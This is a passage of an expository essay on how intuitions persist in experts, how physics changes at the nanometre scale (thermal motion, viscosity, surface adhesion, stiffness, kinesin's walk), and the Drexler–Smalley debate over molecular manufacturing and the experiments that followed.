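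The older group included ten science professors. Their accuracy fell by 9 points on statements that conflicted with intuition, compared with 13 for humanities professors and 20 for non-professors. Those statements slowed the science professors by 0.46 seconds, compared with 0.82 for humanities professors and 0.72 for non-professors. Shtulman and Harrington stress that the differences in delay were not statistically significant, and conclude that scientists are no more immune to the conflict than anyone else. But ten people are too few to rule out a real improvement, and the science professors' delay was more than a third shorter than either other group's. Training clearly made their answers more accurate, and it may also have weakened the conflict.

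### Suppressed but not replaced

Shtulman and Harrington think a scientific education leaves old ideas in place. A child may believe that only things you can see or hold are matter, and later learn that air is matter too. If the lesson replaced the old idea, the adult should answer a question about air as quickly as one about rocks. If both ideas survive, the old one may come to mind first, and the adult would need a little extra time to suppress it before giving the right answer.

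A delay is consistent with suppression but does not prove it. "Fish are alive" is a more familiar thought than "coral is alive", so people may agree with it sooner without having anything to suppress. The researchers matched their statements for length and grammar, but this does not make them equally familiar. Experts may also hesitate over the wording. The expected answer to "ice has heat" is "true", but a physicist who uses "heat" only for energy passing from one thing to another might reasonably object. A half-second delay is also weak evidence of what someone will conclude after a week of calculation.

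Mistakes that come back in adulthood are stronger evidence that childhood ideas persist. When hurried, professional biologists sometimes classify comets as living and orchids as lifeless, much as young children do. Deborah Zaitchik and Gregg Solomon asked people with Alzheimer's disease what it means to be alive. They were more likely to mention movement than eating or breathing, and they tended to say that the sun was alive and flowers were not. Healthy people of the same age did not. The resemblance to children's answers suggests that the childhood idea had survived, although the disease may instead lead people to invent a simple rule afresh.

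*An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics* (Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues, 2021) looked for signs of suppression in the brains of 25 physicists as they judged 128 short statements about physics and biology. They were right about 96.3 percent of the physics statements that agreed with naive ideas and 80.6 percent of those that conflicted with them. They took 4.2 seconds to judge the conflicting statements, compared with 3.5 seconds for the others. Parts of the frontal lobes that people use to hold back a habitual response were also more active during the conflicting statements.

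Those areas are active during many other kinds of mental effort, so the scans alone cannot establish that the physicists were suppressing anything. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues acknowledge this and advise considerable caution. The physicists' delay was also twice as large in physics as in biology, where they had much less training, which does not fit well with the idea that expertise makes suppression easier. The researchers suggest that the physicists may have reasoned more carefully about physics, but the comparison is uncertain because the study did not match the statements in the two subjects. The researchers also scanned only people with doctorates, so they could not determine how much the training had helped.

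Two earlier studies did compare trained and untrained people, using physics students and humanities students. Steve Masson and colleagues showed them diagrams of electric circuits, and Lorie-Marlène Brault Foisy and colleagues showed them films of falling objects. The physics students had more activity in frontal areas when they dealt with the naive ideas. This would be expected if only the physics students had a correct idea and so had to resist the naive one, although they may also have been thinking harder about a subject they knew.

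Training evidently adds knowledge as well. *The neuroscience of advanced scientific concepts*, based on brain scans of ten physics professors, describes how the brain organises advanced concepts using structures that are "plastic", meaning that learning can change them. An expert who still feels drawn to a childhood idea can also have a great deal of sound knowledge that counters it.

### Inborn or learned in childhood

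An idea that lasts a lifetime can be learned. People learn their first language, for example, and rarely lose it. The astronauts' difficulty does not show whether their expectation was inborn or learned, since they had practised catching under Earth gravity since childhood. Studies of children are more useful because they show when an expectation appears and whether it changes.

Babies seem to acquire their expectations about falling during the first year. In Kim and Spelke's *Infants' Sensitivity to Effects of Gravity on Visible Object Motion*, seven-month-olds expected a descending object to speed up, but five-month-olds did not. This is consistent with learning from experience, but the expectation could also develop on a fixed schedule, as teeth do. Other tendencies appear too early to involve much learning. Soon after birth, babies prefer upright moving figures of animals to upside-down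 ones, which may reflect an inborn sensitivity to how gravity affects animals' movement.

By the age of two, children expect things to fall straight down, and this expectation can override other knowledge. *Predicting the outcomes of physical events* (Hood, Carey and Prasada, 2000) describes an earlier experiment in which Bruce Hood dropped a ball into an opaque S-shaped tube. Two-year-olds kept looking for it directly below the bend, where it could not have gone. They did better when the ball appeared to travel up the tube, so falling itself seems to have caused the error.

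Many children later revise this expectation without a physics lesson. In *Development of naive beliefs about moving objects*, children of 6, 8 and 12 had to drop a ball onto a target as they moved past it. Most of the younger ones thought the ball would fall straight down, while most of the 12-year-olds knew to let go before reaching the target.

The belief in curved paths develops differently. Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, gave the curved-tube problem to college students and to children aged 4 to 12. The youngest children did as well as the college students, and school-age children did worse than either. The simpler explanation is that children draw a false lesson from experience. For example, they may notice that people and animals often keep turning as they come out of a bend, and expect balls to do the same. However, an inborn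 belief could also appear late.

The evidence that people learn these expectations is fairly good for curved paths and mixed for gravity. Learned expectations should be easier to retrain for work with molecules than innate ones, but this may take a lot of practice. The children who corrected their aim had spent years dropping things and seeing where they landed, and two weeks in orbit were not enough for the astronauts to adjust.

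## How physics changes at the nanometre scale

The astronauts who moved too early for the ball were wrong only about gravity, but someone who pictures a machine a few nanometres wide is likely to be wrong about how much its parts weigh, how fast they move, and whether they coast, stick or stay still.

Newton's laws still describe most motion at this scale. Ghosh points out in *Scaling Laws* that small systems become counterintuitive well before quantum mechanics is needed to describe them, because shrinking an object changes which effects dominate. A scaling law describes how a quantity changes with an object's length, *L*, when its shape and material stay the same. For example, halving the length of a cube divides its surface area by four and its weight by eight.

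The table compares two diamond cubes at room temperature, one a million times wider than the other.

| Property | Changes with | Cube 1 cm wide | Cube 10 nm wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | *L*³ | 0.034 N | 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ N |
| Energy to lift it by its own height | *L*⁴ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ J | 3.4 × 10⁻²⁸ J |
| Attraction to a perfectly flat surface | *L*² | 20,000 N | 2 × 10⁻⁸ N |
| Average speed from heat alone | 1/*L*^1.5 | 2 nm/s | 2 m/s |
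| Vibrations per second along its length | 1/*L* | 900,000 | 900 billion |

### Weight hardly matters

The small diamond cube is 10 nm on each side, so its volume is 10⁻²⁴ cubic metres. Diamond has a density of about 3,500 kilograms per cubic metre, which gives the cube a mass of 3.5 × 10⁻²¹ kilograms. Multiplying by gravitational acceleration, 9.8 metres per second squared, gives a weight of 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ newtons. Lifting the cube by its own height takes 3.4 × 10⁻²⁸ joules.

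The typical energy of random thermal motion is *kT*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature *kT* is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, about 12 million times the energy needed to lift the cube by its own height and enough to raise it 12 centimetres. If many such cubes were loose in a tall, airless jar and could not stick to anything, they would fly about like a gas, at an average height of 12 centimetres, and never settle on the bottom. The same energy would lift the larger cube by less than a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton.

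In a 1959 talk published as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, Feynman (1960) imagined shrinking a car to a millimetre long, about 1/4,000 of its original length. A part's strength depends on its cross-section, which shrinks with the square of its length, while its weight shrinks with the cube. The tiny car's parts would therefore be far stronger relative to their weight, and Feynman concluded that weight and inertia would hardly matter.

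### Nothing coasts

The Reynolds number measures how much inertia matters compared with viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flow. It equals *ρvL/η*, where *ρ* is the fluid's density, *v* the speed of an object moving through it, *L* the object's length and *η* the viscosity. Water has a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre and a viscosity of 0.001 pascal-seconds. A two-metre-long person swimming in water at one metre per second has a Reynolds number of two million. For a bacterium two thousandths of a millimetre long, swimming at 30 thousandths of a millimetre per second, it is 0.00006.

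Purcell's stopping distance follows from these figures. Suppose the bacterium is a ball with the same density as water. Its mass is *πρL*³/6 and the drag on it is 3*πηLv*, so it loses most of its speed in about *ρL*²/18*η*, or 0.2 millionths of a second. At its swimming speed, it coasts 0.007 nm in that time. Purcell gave a rounded figure of 0.01 nm.

Purcell also concluded that a scallop's way of swimming would not work at a very low Reynolds number. A scallop opens its shell slowly and snaps it shut, and it moves because the fast stroke pushes it further than the slow one. At a very low Reynolds number, the speed of a stroke does not affect how far it pushes the animal. Closing the shell exactly undoes the movement that opening it produced, so an animal with a single hinge ends up where it started. A bacterium needs a motion that does not retrace itself, such as the turning of a corkscrew.

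The diamond cube is one two-hundredth as wide as the bacterium is long, and water stops it even sooner, in less than 0.1 nanoseconds. An engineer therefore cannot rely on a flywheel to keep a nanoscale machine turning in water, or expect a part to keep moving under its own momentum. Under its own weight, the cube would sink through water at about a quarter of a nanometre per second.

### Surfaces stick

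All atoms attract each other weakly at short range through van der Waals forces. For two flat surfaces a distance *D* apart, the attraction per unit area is *A*/(6π*D*³). The Hamaker constant, *A*, depends on the two materials and whatever lies between them, and 10⁻¹⁹ joules is a reasonable round figure for solids. With a gap of 0.3 nm, about the width of an atom, the formula gives 2 × 10⁸ pascals, or nearly 2,000 times atmospheric pressure. The cube's face has an area of 10⁻¹⁶ square metres, so the cube sticks with a force of 2 × 10⁻⁸ newtons, almost 600 billion times its weight.

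The force depends heavily on the gap. At 1 nm it is 37 times weaker, but still more than ten billion times the cube's weight.

By the same formula, the one-centimetre cube should cling to a flat table with a force equal to the weight of two tonnes. It doesn't, because ordinary surfaces are rough and touch at only a few points. People therefore grow up with almost no experience of how strongly clean, flat solids attract each other.

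Feynman predicted that a tiny nut unscrewed from a tiny bolt would not fall off, and would even be hard to remove. He compared this to old films in which a man with molasses on his hands tries to get rid of a glass of water.

The cube would stay on the surface for longer than the age of the universe, because pulling it off takes about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or 700 times the thermal energy *kT*. Someone who had just learned that thermal motion overwhelms weight, or who relied on a general rule that "everything jiggles", might wrongly expect the cube to shake loose, since thermal energy is far larger than the energy needed to lift it.

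Surfaces that stick together can still slide over each other. If the atoms of two hard surfaces do not line up, the sideways forces on them largely cancel, even though the surfaces still resist being pulled apart. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, calculates that a dry bearing with a radius of 2 nm, turning a million times a second, would lose only 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ watts to drag, or about a thousandth of *kT* per turn. Oil would hinder such a bearing, because even a single oil molecule would be an obstacle. Freitas advocates molecular manufacturing, and his figures assume perfect surfaces with no stray molecules. Experts disagree about whether anyone could build such surfaces.

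Feynman had also suggested running small bearings without lubricant, for a different reason. He expected them to lose heat too quickly to overheat. An object's cooling time is proportional to the square of its length, so a car 4,000 times smaller would cool about 16 million times faster. Its engine could not run on petrol, though, because the heat would escape before the fuel could explode.

### Nothing stays still

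A free object has an average thermal energy of 3*kT*/2. Setting this equal to ½*mv*² gives a speed of √(3*kT*/*m*), where *m* is the mass. For the diamond cube that is √(3 × 4.1/3.5), or 1.9 metres per second, faster than most people walk. The one-centimetre cube also moves, but at two nanometres per second, which is too slow to notice.

In water, collisions with molecules turn the small cube around before it has travelled a tenth of a nanometre at that speed. Its path is tangled, and after a second it is typically 16 thousandths of a millimetre from where it started. This is still about 60,000 times as far as it sinks in the same time.

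Everyday objects come to rest as their energy of motion turns into heat. The cube's motion is already heat, so it does not die away like this. Putting a machine in a vacuum does not reduce the average vibration of its parts either; only cooling them does. Freitas quotes Drexler's explanation that a gas molecule hitting a vibrating part is as likely to take energy from it as to add some.

Random motion can also be useful. Purcell showed that a bacterium gains almost nothing by stirring the water around it, because random motion brings food molecules to it faster than stirring does. It has to swim about 0.03 millimetres, many times its own length, before swimming gets it to new food sooner than waiting does.

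### How stiffness limits the blur

An engineer who wants a part to stay in one place has to hold it with something stiff. Drexler devoted a chapter of *Nanosystems*, his 1992 book on molecular machinery, to the uncertainty in a part's position. The basic formula treats the part as a weight on a spring. Pushing it a distance *x* from its resting place stores an energy of ½*k*ₛ*x*², where *k*ₛ is the stiffness in newtons per metre. Thermal motion supplies ½*kT* on average, so the typical displacement is

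σ = √(*kT*/*k*ₛ)

Freitas considers a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre typical of nanometre-sized parts made of diamond-like material. At room temperature, the standard deviation of such a part's position due to thermal vibration, σ, is √(4.1 × 10⁻²¹/10) metres, or 0.02 nm. Cooling the part with liquid nitrogen only halves σ.

Suppose a machine has to place an atom at one of two sites 0.15 nm apart, the distance between bonded carbon atoms. It risks choosing the wrong one if its tip is more than half that distance, 0.075 nm, out of place. The standard bell curve gives the chance of this at any moment:

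| Stiffness | Thermal blur, σ | Chance of being over 0.075 nm out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 N/m | 0.20 nm | 7 in 10 |
| 1 N/m | 0.064 nm | 1 in 4 |
| 10 N/m | 0.020 nm | 1 in 5,000 |
| 20 N/m | 0.014 nm | 1 in 6 million |

Doubling the stiffness from 10 to 20 newtons per metre reduces the blur by less than a third but makes errors more than a thousand times rarer. Few people would guess this from experience with tools, where a slightly stiffer arm is only slightly better. The lowest stiffness in the table is realistic, since *Nanomedicine, Volume I* gives about 0.1 newtons per metre for parts that touch without a chemical bond.

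How steadily a tool's tip can be held depends on the combined stiffness of everything between the tip and the object it works on. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* makes this point about a proposed assembler, and compares working with a shaky tip to a person with Parkinson's disease repairing a wristwatch. If ten parts connected end to end each have a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the chain has a stiffness of 1 newton per metre, and its tip will be too far out of position about a quarter of the time.

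Thermal motion depends on a part's shape as much as its material. For diamond-like rods 10 nm long, Freitas gives a thermal displacement of about 0.01 nm if the rod is 1 nm wide, 0.02 nm if it is 0.5 nm wide and 0.10 nm if it is 0.3 nm wide. The first two figures roughly match a simple calculation for a rod stretching along its length, but rods bend more easily than they stretch. If the widest rod were clamped at one end, the other end would wobble sideways by about 0.12 nm, nearly the length of a carbon-carbon bond.

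Thermal vibration is overwhelmingly more important than quantum effects for nanomechanical parts at room temperature, according to McGraw Hill's reference work AccessScience, though people who have read a little physics may expect quantum mechanics to cause most of the blur. Freitas estimates that quantum effects blur the position of a carbon atom held by a single bond by 0.015 nm, about 5 percent of the atom's width. He treated radians per second as cycles per second, and correcting this reduces the blur to 0.006 nm, or 2 percent, which strengthens his conclusion that atoms have definite enough positions to build with.

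### Small machines can run fast

A small bell rings at a higher pitch than a large one of the same shape because it vibrates faster. Diamond cubes also vibrate faster the smaller they are. One vibration along a cube's length takes as long as sound needs to cross the cube and return, and sound travels through diamond at about 18,000 metres per second. A one-centimetre cube therefore vibrates about 900,000 times a second, and a 10 nm cube about 900 billion times.

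Rotating machines follow the same rule. Feynman noted that the stress in a flywheel stays the same if it spins proportionally faster as it shrinks. A wheel 10 centimetres wide that turns 100 times a second is under the same stress as a 10 nm wheel that turns a billion times a second, and both rims move at about 31 metres per second. Viewers of an animation would get no sense of this, because the animator would have to slow the small wheel down enormously.

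The rule gives the speed at which a stiff, dry machine could run without breaking, but a real machine may be much slower. A person with legs about a metre long takes about two steps a second. Legs 10 nm long are 100 million times shorter, so the rule would allow 200 million steps a second. The protein kinesin, which has legs of roughly that size, takes at most a few hundred steps a second. It works in water and spends most of its time waiting for chemical reactions.

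Electrical parts need more redesign than mechanical ones. Feynman pointed out that a large magnet contains millions of regions, each magnetised in its own direction, while a small enough magnet has room for only one. As a circuit shrinks, its natural frequency rises, but electrical resistance becomes a more serious problem.

### How kinesin walks

Kinesin carries cargo along microtubules, the stiff fibres that act as tracks inside cells. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* compares it to a cargo robot that steps along the fibre up to 200 times a second, moving one "foot" forward while the other holds on. One foot does hold on while the other moves, but the comparison leaves out how the moving foot reaches its next position.

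Biologists call the feet "heads". A step goes roughly like this:

1. One head grips the microtubule. The other hangs loose on a flexible link and moves about at random.
2. A molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, binds to the gripping head. Part of the link then fastens along that head and points forwards.
3. The loose head still moves at random, but now mostly in the space ahead. It bumps into the next binding site, 8 nm in front of the gripping head, and sticks there.
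4. The rear head splits its ATP and lets go, and the two heads exchange roles.

Kinesin's loose head has to travel 16 nm in each step. If it were free, a head 5 nm wide would wander that far in a couple of millionths of a second, though its link to the other head probably slows it somewhat. Even at 200 steps a second, each step lasts five thousandths of a second, so the movement takes up very little of that time.

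The fuel makes a forward step more likely to last than a backward one, but it does not overpower the random motion. One molecule of ATP provides about 20 *kT*, while the water exchanges roughly *kT* with the loose head billions of times between steps. Without fuel, the random motion could not carry cargo in one direction, because a machine cannot get useful work from heat alone, as Freitas says of nanorobots. If an experimenter pulls kinesin backwards with about 7 piconewtons (trillionths of a newton), it steps back about as often as forward.

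The loose head relies on random motion to find its next site on the track. Many animations instead show it swinging smoothly forward and landing there, and they leave out the water. Showing the water would hide the protein, and the real motion would be a blur. But a viewer is likely to conclude that the fuel throws the head forward and that random motion only gets in the way. Biophysicists still disagree about how much the fastening of the link pulls the head forward and how much it only keeps the head from going back, but neither account resembles a person walking.

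An engineer who took the animation literally might make the link stiff to suppress the random motion. Stiffness helps a machine that has to hold an atom in place, but it would stop kinesin from walking, because the loose head needs that motion to reach its binding site.

### Intuitions that survive

Some everyday expectations hold at this scale because they depend on geometry or the balance of forces, which do not change with size. A lever with one arm ten times as long as the other still multiplies force by ten. A thick beam still bends less than a thin one, and a part still fits only into a hole of the right shape.

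Levers work as expected if they are stiff and the forces on them are large enough. Moving something 1 nm against a force of 4 piconewtons takes an energy of *kT*, so thermal motion will often reverse a push much weaker than that. Kinesin, which pulls with up to about 7 piconewtons over a step of 8 nm, is not far above this limit. A carbon–carbon bond withstands several thousand piconewtons, so a lever made of strongly bonded atoms could exert forces large enough that thermal motion hardly matters.

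A lever also magnifies any wobble. Feynman described this in a chain of pantographs, jointed frames that copy a hand's movements on a smaller scale. Because the joints are slightly loose, the last pantograph would shake too badly to be useful. He proposed making more accurate tools at each stage before going on to the next. Keeping the arms short and thick reduces wobble caused by heat. Doubling the length of a rod clamped at one end makes its tip wobble almost three times as far, and halving its width makes the tip wobble four times as far.

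Parts can be easier to fit together at the nanometre scale than in a workshop. Two steel bolts always differ slightly, but two molecules of the same kind contain the same atoms in the same arrangement. Feynman gave the example of a machine 100 atoms high. If its height is correct to within half a percent, it must be exactly 100 atoms high, so every copy made to that tolerance has the same height.

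But the parts have to keep their shape, and the difference between a good fit and a bad one has to be much larger than the blur caused by thermal motion. Diamond-like parts can meet both conditions. Proteins are softer, and many change shape when another molecule binds. Their fit also depends on electric charge and on how strongly each surface attracts water, which a drawing of the shape does not show. Even so, the lock-and-key comparison is a fairly good guide to which site on a microtubule a kinesin head will grip, though not to how the head gets there.

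## The experts' dispute over molecular manufacturing

Nanoscale physics allows both machines so stiff that heat barely moves their parts and machines, like kinesin, that are loose enough for random motion to produce much of their movement. Experts have argued for decades about whether people could build factories from the stiff kind. The main participants all knew about thermal noise and sticky surfaces, so their dispute is a good test of whether experts can tell which of them is being misled by intuition.

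### Drexler's proposal

Drexler started from biology. In 1981 he compared the parts of ordinary machines with molecules found in living things, in a table that Bensaude-Vincent (2004) reprints in *Two Cultures of Nanotechnology?* These are some of his pairs:

| Machine part | Molecular example |
|---|---|
| Cable | Collagen |
| Drive shaft | Tail of a bacterium |
| Bearing | Single chemical bond |
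| Pump | Proteins in a cell membrane |
| Production line | Enzymes and ribosomes |

Drexler concluded that people could build molecular machines too, but he thought proteins were too weak to be good engineering materials. He wanted to use proteins only for a first generation of tools, which would help people make stiffer machines from materials like diamond. *Nanosystems*, which grew out of his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sets out the calculations for such machines.

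The factory Drexler had in mind contains no liquid. Computers control it, conveyors carry the parts, and positioning devices of several sizes join small parts into larger ones. The smallest devices guide chemical reactions by pressing reactive molecules against a workpiece at chosen points, a process called mechanosynthesis. He compared ordinary chemistry to shaking a box of car parts in the hope of getting a car.

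He expected mechanical positioning to help in two ways. Molecules that never meet cannot react with each other, so a machine that controls their movements prevents most unwanted reactions. It can also hold two molecules at the best angle while their own vibrations bring them together more than a trillion times a second. If each step lasts a millionth of a second, the molecules have about a million chances to react.

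### Smalley's fingers

The chemist Richard Smalley won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow cages of carbon atoms. He said that Drexler's first book had led him into nanotechnology, but he came to believe molecular assemblers were impossible. *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, his 2001 article in Scientific American, opens by asking how soon assemblers will arrive and answers "never".

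Bueno's *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology* quotes the two objections that made Smalley's article famous. Smalley argued that a machine would need many fingers to control every atom in a reaction. Because the fingers are also made of atoms, they would be too "fat" to all fit into a space about a nanometre wide. They would also be "sticky". An atom would bond to the finger carrying it, so the machine often could not release it in the right place.

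Drexler replied that his machines would handle reactive molecules rather than single atoms. Chemical bonds already hold a molecule together, so a machine does not need a finger for each atom. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* adds that many reactions involve only two molecules, so one can sit on a surface while a single tool brings the other to it. These replies answer the first objection well.

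Stickiness is a more serious problem, because a tool has to bond to its cargo and then release it. In 2004 David Mann, Robert Freitas, Ralph Merkle and a colleague simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool failed to release the carbon in four runs out of five with germanium in its tip, and in every run with silicon. In a later, more elaborate simulation, the germanium tip worked every time. Smalley was therefore right that release is difficult, but a designer can look for a tip that does it. The two simulations also disagreed badly about the germanium tip, and only an experiment could show which was right.

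Smalley also calculated that a single assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make 30 grams of anything, so he concluded that assemblers would have to copy themselves. Drexler's first book had given the same impression, but by 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, another advocate of molecular manufacturing, were developing designs for large factories that did not depend on self-copying machines.

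### The argument about water

The two men's best-known exchange appeared in Chemical & Engineering News, where Baum (2003) introduced four of their letters under the title *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler wrote that his assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, did not need fingers. Smalley took him to mean that they would contain something like enzymes. He argued that enzymes work only in water, so a machine that used them could not make anything that water destroys, just as living things make wood and bone but cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. A machine that worked without water, he wrote, would need a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries".

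Drexler answered that his factories contained no enzymes. A reader gave a different reply in a comment on *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?*, a Soft Machines blog post by the physicist Richard Jones. The reader cited the chemist Alexander Klibanov's finding that enzymes can work without water, and sometimes work better. Klibanov's enzymes show that Smalley overstated his case, but they are poor evidence that a completely dry machine would work, because they sat in organic liquids and kept a little water on their surfaces.

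Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reprints a June 2004 letter in which Drexler said that no scientist had been willing to endorse Smalley's claim about water. This was his own count, but manufacturers already make metals, semiconductors and diamond from hot gases, as he had pointed out, which is enough to show that useful chemistry does not need water.

### Whether a reaction needs a guide

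Smalley's last letter contained a better argument. If two molecules have ten atoms each, it takes 60 numbers to describe the positions of their atoms, three for each. A reaction follows a particular path through this 60-dimensional space. A robot arm that holds one of the molecules controls at most six of the numbers, three for its position and three for its orientation. Smalley concluded that pushing molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, and he compared it to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together.

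Nobody can picture 60 dimensions, so intuition is little help in judging how serious this obstacle is. Jones, then at the University of Sheffield, was sceptical of Drexler's plans, but he rejected Smalley's argument because it would make ordinary chemistry impossible too. In his post on Soft Machines, he considers a chemist who simply heats a flask. The chemist controls none of the 60 numbers, yet often gets the desired product. Jones explains this by treating energy as height in a landscape. The starting molecules lie in one valley and the products in another, and the atoms almost always cross by the lowest pass.

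How often the wrong reaction occurs depends on how much higher its energy barrier is than that of the intended reaction. If the two routes are otherwise alike, the proportion of wrong reactions is about *e*^(−Δ*E*/*kT*), where Δ*E* is the difference in energy between the barriers and *kT* is the thermal energy.

| Wrong pass is higher by | Wrong reactions |
|---|---|
| 4 *kT* | 1 in 55 |
| 10 *kT* | 1 in 22,000 |
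| 20 *kT* | 1 in 500 million |

A chemist can often tolerate one failure in 55, because purification removes the faulty molecules. A machine building a solid part cannot easily remove a wrong atom once other atoms cover it. Even at one failure in 500 million steps, a part built in a billion steps would contain about two faults.

Smalley suspected that the reactions reliable enough for Drexler's purposes would make "a very, very short list". His argument about dimensions does not establish this, but Drexler had not shown that the list was long. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who moves atoms and molecules with microscopes, criticised both sides in an interview quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*. He said that Smalley had misunderstood key parts of mechanosynthesis. He also said that he had never seen why its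 supporters expected to extend it to nearly every element.

### Working against the grain

Jones doubted Drexler's approach for a reason that did not depend on chemistry. In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), he accepts that Drexler's machines would probably not break any physical law, but argues that they work "against the grain" of the nanoscale. Their parts have to fit closely while heat shakes them, and their surfaces have to slide without sticking. Cells make use of this shaking and stickiness. Their soft molecules change shape when water molecules hit them, and assemble themselves using sticky patches on their surfaces. Jones therefore recommends copying how cells are designed, and considers Drexler's approach the least likely to produce results.

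He put the contrast into equations at a debate in Nottingham, which Scott, Jones and Moriarty (2005) recorded in *Nanotechnology: radical new science or plus ça change?* A sixteenth-century mine pump follows Newton's rule that force equals mass times acceleration. For a molecular machine in water, inertia is negligible and the motion follows the Langevin equation, which then reduces to

*γv* = *F* + *ξ*(*t*)

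Here *v* is the velocity of a part, *γ* measures the drag on it, *F* is the force the machine applies, and *ξ*(*t*) is the random push from the surrounding water at time *t*. When the random push is much larger than *F*, designers cannot control where a part goes from moment to moment. The best they can do is make steps in one direction more likely to last, as kinesin does.

Drexler's answer was to remove the water and use stiff solids, in which strong bonds hold every atom in place. Heat still shakes the parts, but by much less than their own width. He emailed his complaints about the Physics World article, and Jones published a summary of them. Drexler objected to Jones's use of an artist's picture of a tiny submarine, because he had not drawn it himself. He also argued that smooth diamond surfaces would slide past each other with very little friction, and pointed out that evolution had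 never had the opportunity to produce machines that work without water.

The last point is strong, because we can learn a lot from kinesin about machines in warm water but very little about dry ones. Jones replied that a design is only good for a particular environment, and that Drexler's machines might work in a vacuum at 3 kelvins, close to absolute zero. A reader of his blog objected that Drexler and Freitas had done their calculations for room temperature.

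Jones later broke his general criticism into questions that researchers could answer. In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, published on Soft Machines, he notes that some small diamond particles have a coating of graphite-like carbon, so a diamond gear might not keep its designed shape. He accepts that *Nanosystems* uses the right method to calculate thermal noise, but says that Drexler applied it to only one design, an arm that positions molecules. Simulations of other machines held the mountings perfectly still, although real mountings would also shake. He also cites simulations of sliding diamond that gave far more friction than *Nanosystems* had estimated.

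His fifth challenge concerns the seals. A dry factory has to take in raw materials while keeping out almost every molecule of water and oxygen. Even a very selective pump, one that let in a single stray for every million molecules it was meant to admit, would let in a thousand strays with every billion. Drexler's design uses a wheel with pockets that fit only the right molecule, and several wheels in a row could remove strays that the first one missed. Jones thought this too sketchy to judge. He later told an interviewer, in Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, that there had not been much progress on the six challenges. Work on the first three had stopped around 2008, and he knew of none on the seals or on motor design.

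### One enzyme, two lessons

Two speakers at the Nottingham debate used the same molecule, ATP synthase, to support opposite conclusions. This enzyme makes most of the fuel in cells. Protons flowing through a membrane turn a shaft inside the enzyme, and as it turns, the shaft forces the fuel's ingredients together.

Jones said that the enzyme converts energy with an efficiency of more than 95 percent because it exploits the special physics of its surroundings. John Storrs Hall, the chief scientist of the simulation company Nanorex, saw an electric motor and a drive shaft in the same enzyme. He observed that cats have no wheels and birds have no propellers. Evolution had produced rotating machinery only at the nanoscale, so he inferred that physics there must favour mechanical engineering.

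Both descriptions of the enzyme are accurate. It has a shaft that turns, and it is made of flexible protein and works in warm water. The two men disagreed about which of these features a designer should copy, and studying the enzyme further will not show whether a dry diamond version would work.

Each camp accused the other of relying on intuitions from elsewhere. Smalley told Drexler he was living in a "pretend world" where atoms go wherever a computer program sends them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes many of the critics' objections as "primarily intuitive" and points to the motors, bearings and ratchets in living cells. Drexler's supporters also thought the critics were generalising from biology and from chemistry in liquids, the only molecular engineering they had seen work.

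Bueno attributes much of the disagreement to training. As an engineer, Drexler asked whether an assembler design was consistent with the laws of physics. Smalley, as a chemist, asked how anyone would carry out and control each reaction in a laboratory. Answering one question does not settle the other, so each man could feel that his opponent was avoiding the point. Bensaude-Vincent finds a similar division in how the two camps saw living things. Both described cells as full of machines, but Drexler pictured rigid parts that follow a program, while the chemists admired materials that organise themselves.

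Experts' training did not fully determine their judgements. Jones defended Drexler's chemistry against Smalley even though he expected Drexler's project to fail, which suggests that experts can recognise a bad argument on their own side when it is precise enough to check. Magazines may have made it harder for everyone else to do the same. Kaplan and Radin (2011) argue in *Bounding an emerging technology* that publications such as Chemical & Engineering News helped reduce a complicated set of uncertainties to two polarised views.

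Drexler ended his open letter by quoting Smalley, who had once said that scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, and that those who call it impossible are probably wrong. So far the remark has been fairly accurate about both Drexler, who called molecular manufacturing possible, and Smalley, who called it impossible.

### What experiments have settled

Drexler asked in both of his letters for an independent scientific review. The US National Research Council published one in 2006, as part of its assessment of the government's nanotechnology programme. The committee found that researchers could make theoretical calculations about molecular manufacturing systems, but that nobody could reliably predict which reactions the systems could carry out, or their speed, error rate or efficiency. It recommended funding researchers whose experiments could be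 linked to the theory. The committee neither concluded that such systems could never work nor confirmed Drexler's claim that his analysis had survived a decade of scrutiny.

By then several groups had caused reactions by moving molecules into place. Ho and Lee did so with carbon monoxide and iron at 13 kelvins. Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to join two iodobenzene molecules into one biphenyl molecule at 20 kelvins. Jones suspected that Smalley's argument would have ruled out this sort of reaction. He also noted that the experimenters had to add and remove electrons, because pushing the molecules together was not enough.

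Later experiments relaxed both conditions. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Osaka removed a single silicon atom from a surface and put one back by mechanical contact alone. In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues exchanged tin and silicon atoms between a tip and a surface at room temperature, and arranged a few of them into letters.

These results show that people can guide reactions by position, which was the point most in doubt in 2001, but they are still very far from a factory. A diamond cube 10 nm wide contains about 176,000 atoms. Even at one atom a minute, which is optimistic, a microscope would need four months to build it. One of Drexler's devices, at a million steps a second, would need less than a fifth of a second.

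Machines of the kind Jones preferred have done more. In 2010 Nadrian Seeman's group at New York University made a DNA "walker" that moved past three stations and collected gold particles from whichever the researchers had switched on. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester reported a ring-shaped molecule that travels along a track, picks up amino acids and joins them in order, much as a ribosome does but far more slowly.

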